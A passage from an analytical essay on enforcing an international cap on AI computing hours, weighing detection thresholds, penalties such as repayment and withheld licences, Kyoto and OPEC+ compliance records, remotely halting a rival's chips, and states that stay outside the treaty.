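A trigger of 180 million hours barely deters anyone from hiding 55 million hours. A trigger of zero suspends the cap two-thirds of the time, yet hiding 55 million hours raises the chance of an alarm no more than it does with a trigger of 55 million. A trigger of zero may even weaken deterrence, since members lose little from another suspension when the agreement is usually suspended anyway.

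In Green and Porter's model, firms punish everyone because they cannot tell who cheated. Inspectors can examine each operator separately, so a treaty can usually penalise only the operator responsible and keep the cap in force for the rest. The parties should still keep to fixed thresholds. If they excused every 5-million-hour excess that had a plausible explanation, each operator would soon exceed its limit by that much and offer an explanation.

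### Which responses are available, and to whom

| Response, from mildest to most severe | Who can carry it out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment | Licence signers, or B itself | B has to remain in the treaty |
| Loss of transfer rights | Other operators and witnesses, by refusing B's transfers | It hardly affects an operator that never trades |
| Financial liability | Courts in state X, or whoever holds a deposit from B | A rich operator may treat the fine as a price |
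| Withheld licences | Enough signers to block a licence | Essential services may stop too |
| Stopped chip supply | States that host the chip makers | B's existing chips keep running |
| Sanctions | Any state, alone or with others | They also harm the states that impose them |
| Withdrawal | Any state | It removes the limit on that state's operators |

Repayment is the only one of these that directly offsets the excess. Baker and colleagues also list reciprocal non-compliance, which would increase the total excess. If A, C and D each answered B's excess with 12 million hours of their own, the world would exceed the cap by 48 million hours. They also include cyber and physical attacks, and hope that such damaging responses will deter violations without anyone having to use them.

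Al Ramiah and colleagues use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for enforcement. A state that violates it can lose access to civilian nuclear technology and face sanctions from the UN Security Council. Security Council sanctions would work poorly against the United States and China, the two most important parties to a compute cap, because each can veto them. Withholding licences and deposits avoids the veto only if the parties arrange it before anyone cheats.

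### Kyoto's multiplier and OPEC+'s repayments

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–2012. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up 1.3 times the excess in the next period, draw up a plan for doing so and stop selling emission allowances. By the condition above, a multiplier of 1.3 deters only if the chance of detection exceeds 77%, even if the penalty is immediate.

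No country's allocation was ever reduced at that rate. In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) found that all 36 fully participating countries complied, nine of them with the help of purchased emission credits. The collapse of industry in eastern Europe after 1990 had made compliance easy for many of the others. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced its withdrawal in 2011 and left a year later, before the final accounting. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but refused limits for the second period, so they would have had no allocation from which to deduct a penalty.

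The milder penalty, suspension from emissions trading, had more effect. Kyoto's compliance committee suspended Greece in 2008 because of faults in its reporting, and restored its trading rights later that year after Greece had fixed the faults.

OPEC+, a group of oil exporters that includes OPEC members, Russia and others, asks countries to repay overproduction barrel for barrel. Argus Media's *Opec overproducers issue new compensation plans* reports that seven members exceeded their targets by a cumulative 4.573 million barrels a day between January 2024 and March 2025. This is the sum of the monthly excesses and equals roughly 140 million barrels. By July 2025 the total for six of the countries had reached 4.779 million barrels a day, according to Argus Media's *Opec+ overproducers update compensation plans* (2025), and they had put off most of the repayment until 2026.

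The four countries then fell further behind, presumably because they had missed earlier instalments or overproduced again. Rigzone's *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans from 4 Countries* (2026) lists monthly repayments for March to June 2026 that add up to 3.18 million barrels a day. By April the total for the same months was 3.797 million, according to TASS's *OPEC+ states to compensate for 3.797 mbd of excess oil production*.

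The later record is hard to interpret because the wartime blockade of the Strait of Hormuz cut Gulf output regardless of quotas. But Kazakhstan, which owed the largest compensatory cuts, was producing about 8% above its quota in October, according to UA.News' *Kazakhstan asks OPEC+ to raise its oil capacity assessment*. Kazakhstan and Iraq also want OPEC+ to recognise more of their production capacity, which would justify larger quotas. BAQ.KZ's *Казахстан не согласился с оценкой своих нефтедобывающих мощностей в ОПЕК+* reports that this dispute prevented agreement on quotas for 2027, and that Iraq threatened to leave.

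In both cases the parties could see the excess but had trouble enforcing the deduction. If $q$ is the chance that a detected breach leads to the full deduction, the condition becomes $pqkd > 1$. With $p$ at 0.4, $q$ at 0.5 and no delay, $k$ must exceed 5. A compute cap with working licences could do much better than OPEC+, because the signers can deduct hours before issuing them, whereas an oil producer has to choose to pump less. The treaty should also require a year's notice of withdrawal, so that an operator's state cannot leave before the deduction.

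### Plan A's power to halt a rival's compute

The AI Futures Project's Plan A adds a much harsher response for emergencies. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, recommends combining two safeguards. New chips would stop working without regular codes from the rival country, and new data centres would be built within the rival's reach, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If a rival moved to seize a site, Kokotajlo expects the staff there would destroy the chips first.

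Kokotajlo's case for deterrence is that a country halting its rival's chips would expect to lose its own, so it would act only against something it feared more, such as a rival rushing to build superintelligence. For lesser disputes it would use tariffs or ordinary diplomacy. Halting the chips would also stop both sides from using the compute they had built up under the deal to race faster after the deal collapsed.

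The interviewer, citing the researcher Tom Davidson, objects that the threat is weaker than nuclear retaliation, because a government whose rival cheats can keep its own economy intact by doing nothing, and the rival may count on that. Kokotajlo concedes that governments might let a country go ahead if the danger seemed modest, but argues that the world would still have gained several years of slower, more open development.

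Governments might also fail to recognise when to act, since the warning could come from experts who disagree, as a critic of the AI Futures Project's plan pointed out. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that when data centres are vulnerable, a false alarm could prompt a government to seize or destroy them, because it may lose its chance if it waits. Nuclear forces are more stable partly because enough of them can survive an attack to strike back.

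States could also use the power to halt each other's chips in disputes over trade or territory. If states X and Y did this, X would lose 1,400 million chip-hours a quarter and Y only 600 million. Y could threaten such a halt over a tariff, and X would have to guess whether Y was bluffing.

The threat is hardly credible for an ordinary breach of a cap, since Y would not give up 600 million hours because B exceeded its cap by 12 million. A more proportionate response would be for Y to withhold codes from about 14,000 of B's H100s for a quarter once the panel had reached a finding, which would recover 30 million hours. But the less Y loses by withholding codes, the more tempting it becomes to do so in other disputes. Requiring the panel's approval would help, provided the codes came from several states and Y could not withhold them alone.

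### States that never join

These penalties do not bind a state that has not signed. Suppose an outsider uses 100 million hours a quarter and doubles its use every nine months. After three years it would use 1,600 million hours a quarter. To hold the world total at 2,000 million, members would have to cut their own use from 2,000 million to 400 million. C's one-fifth share would then be 80 million hours, far less than the 216 million its essential services need.

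Members would probably leave long before that. The United Arab Emirates quit OPEC and OPEC+ in 2026 after complaining about its quota for years. *No more quotas* (The National, 2026) puts the quota at 3.4 million barrels a day and the country's capacity at 4.85 million, so it could use about 70% of its capacity, close to the 74% in the four-operator example. Qatar had left in 2019 and Angola in 2024 (Ziady, Salem and Tamimi, *UAE quits OPEC in blow to cartel*, 2026). Each departure makes restraint by the remaining members less effective. Without the Emirates, OPEC's share of world crude output could fall from 35% to 31% (Times of Oman, *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%*, 2026).

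Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China restrained only themselves, the next developer would catch up with the frontier in a couple of years. They expect the two countries to attract most others by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and to use sanctions and export controls against holdouts. *Introducing Plan A* similarly offers other countries data centres and a share of AI wealth, but treats asking for their consent as a courtesy because they could do little with AI on their own. Friedman thinks this underrates Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies supply chips or the machines that make them, and which would demand a lot in return for cooperating. Because others depend on these suppliers, the four countries' membership matters more than their own use of compute would suggest.

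The Montreal Protocol bars its members from trading controlled chemicals with states outside the treaty. A compute treaty could likewise bar members from selling AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members, or renting them computing time. The ban would slow a non-member that depends on imports, but smuggling would weaken it, and a state with its own chip industry could keep adding computing capacity.

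The parties could also delay the cap until enough states joined. Kyoto took effect only after at least 55 countries ratified it, including industrial countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. For a compute treaty, a threshold of 55% of compute would leave far too much outside the cap, and 90% or 95% seems more reasonable. If outside use later passed an agreed level, the treaty could let members' allocations rise by a set amount, so that a worried state could respond without leaving. An outsider could then loosen the cap for all members by growing, which gives them a strong reason to enforce the chip ban early.
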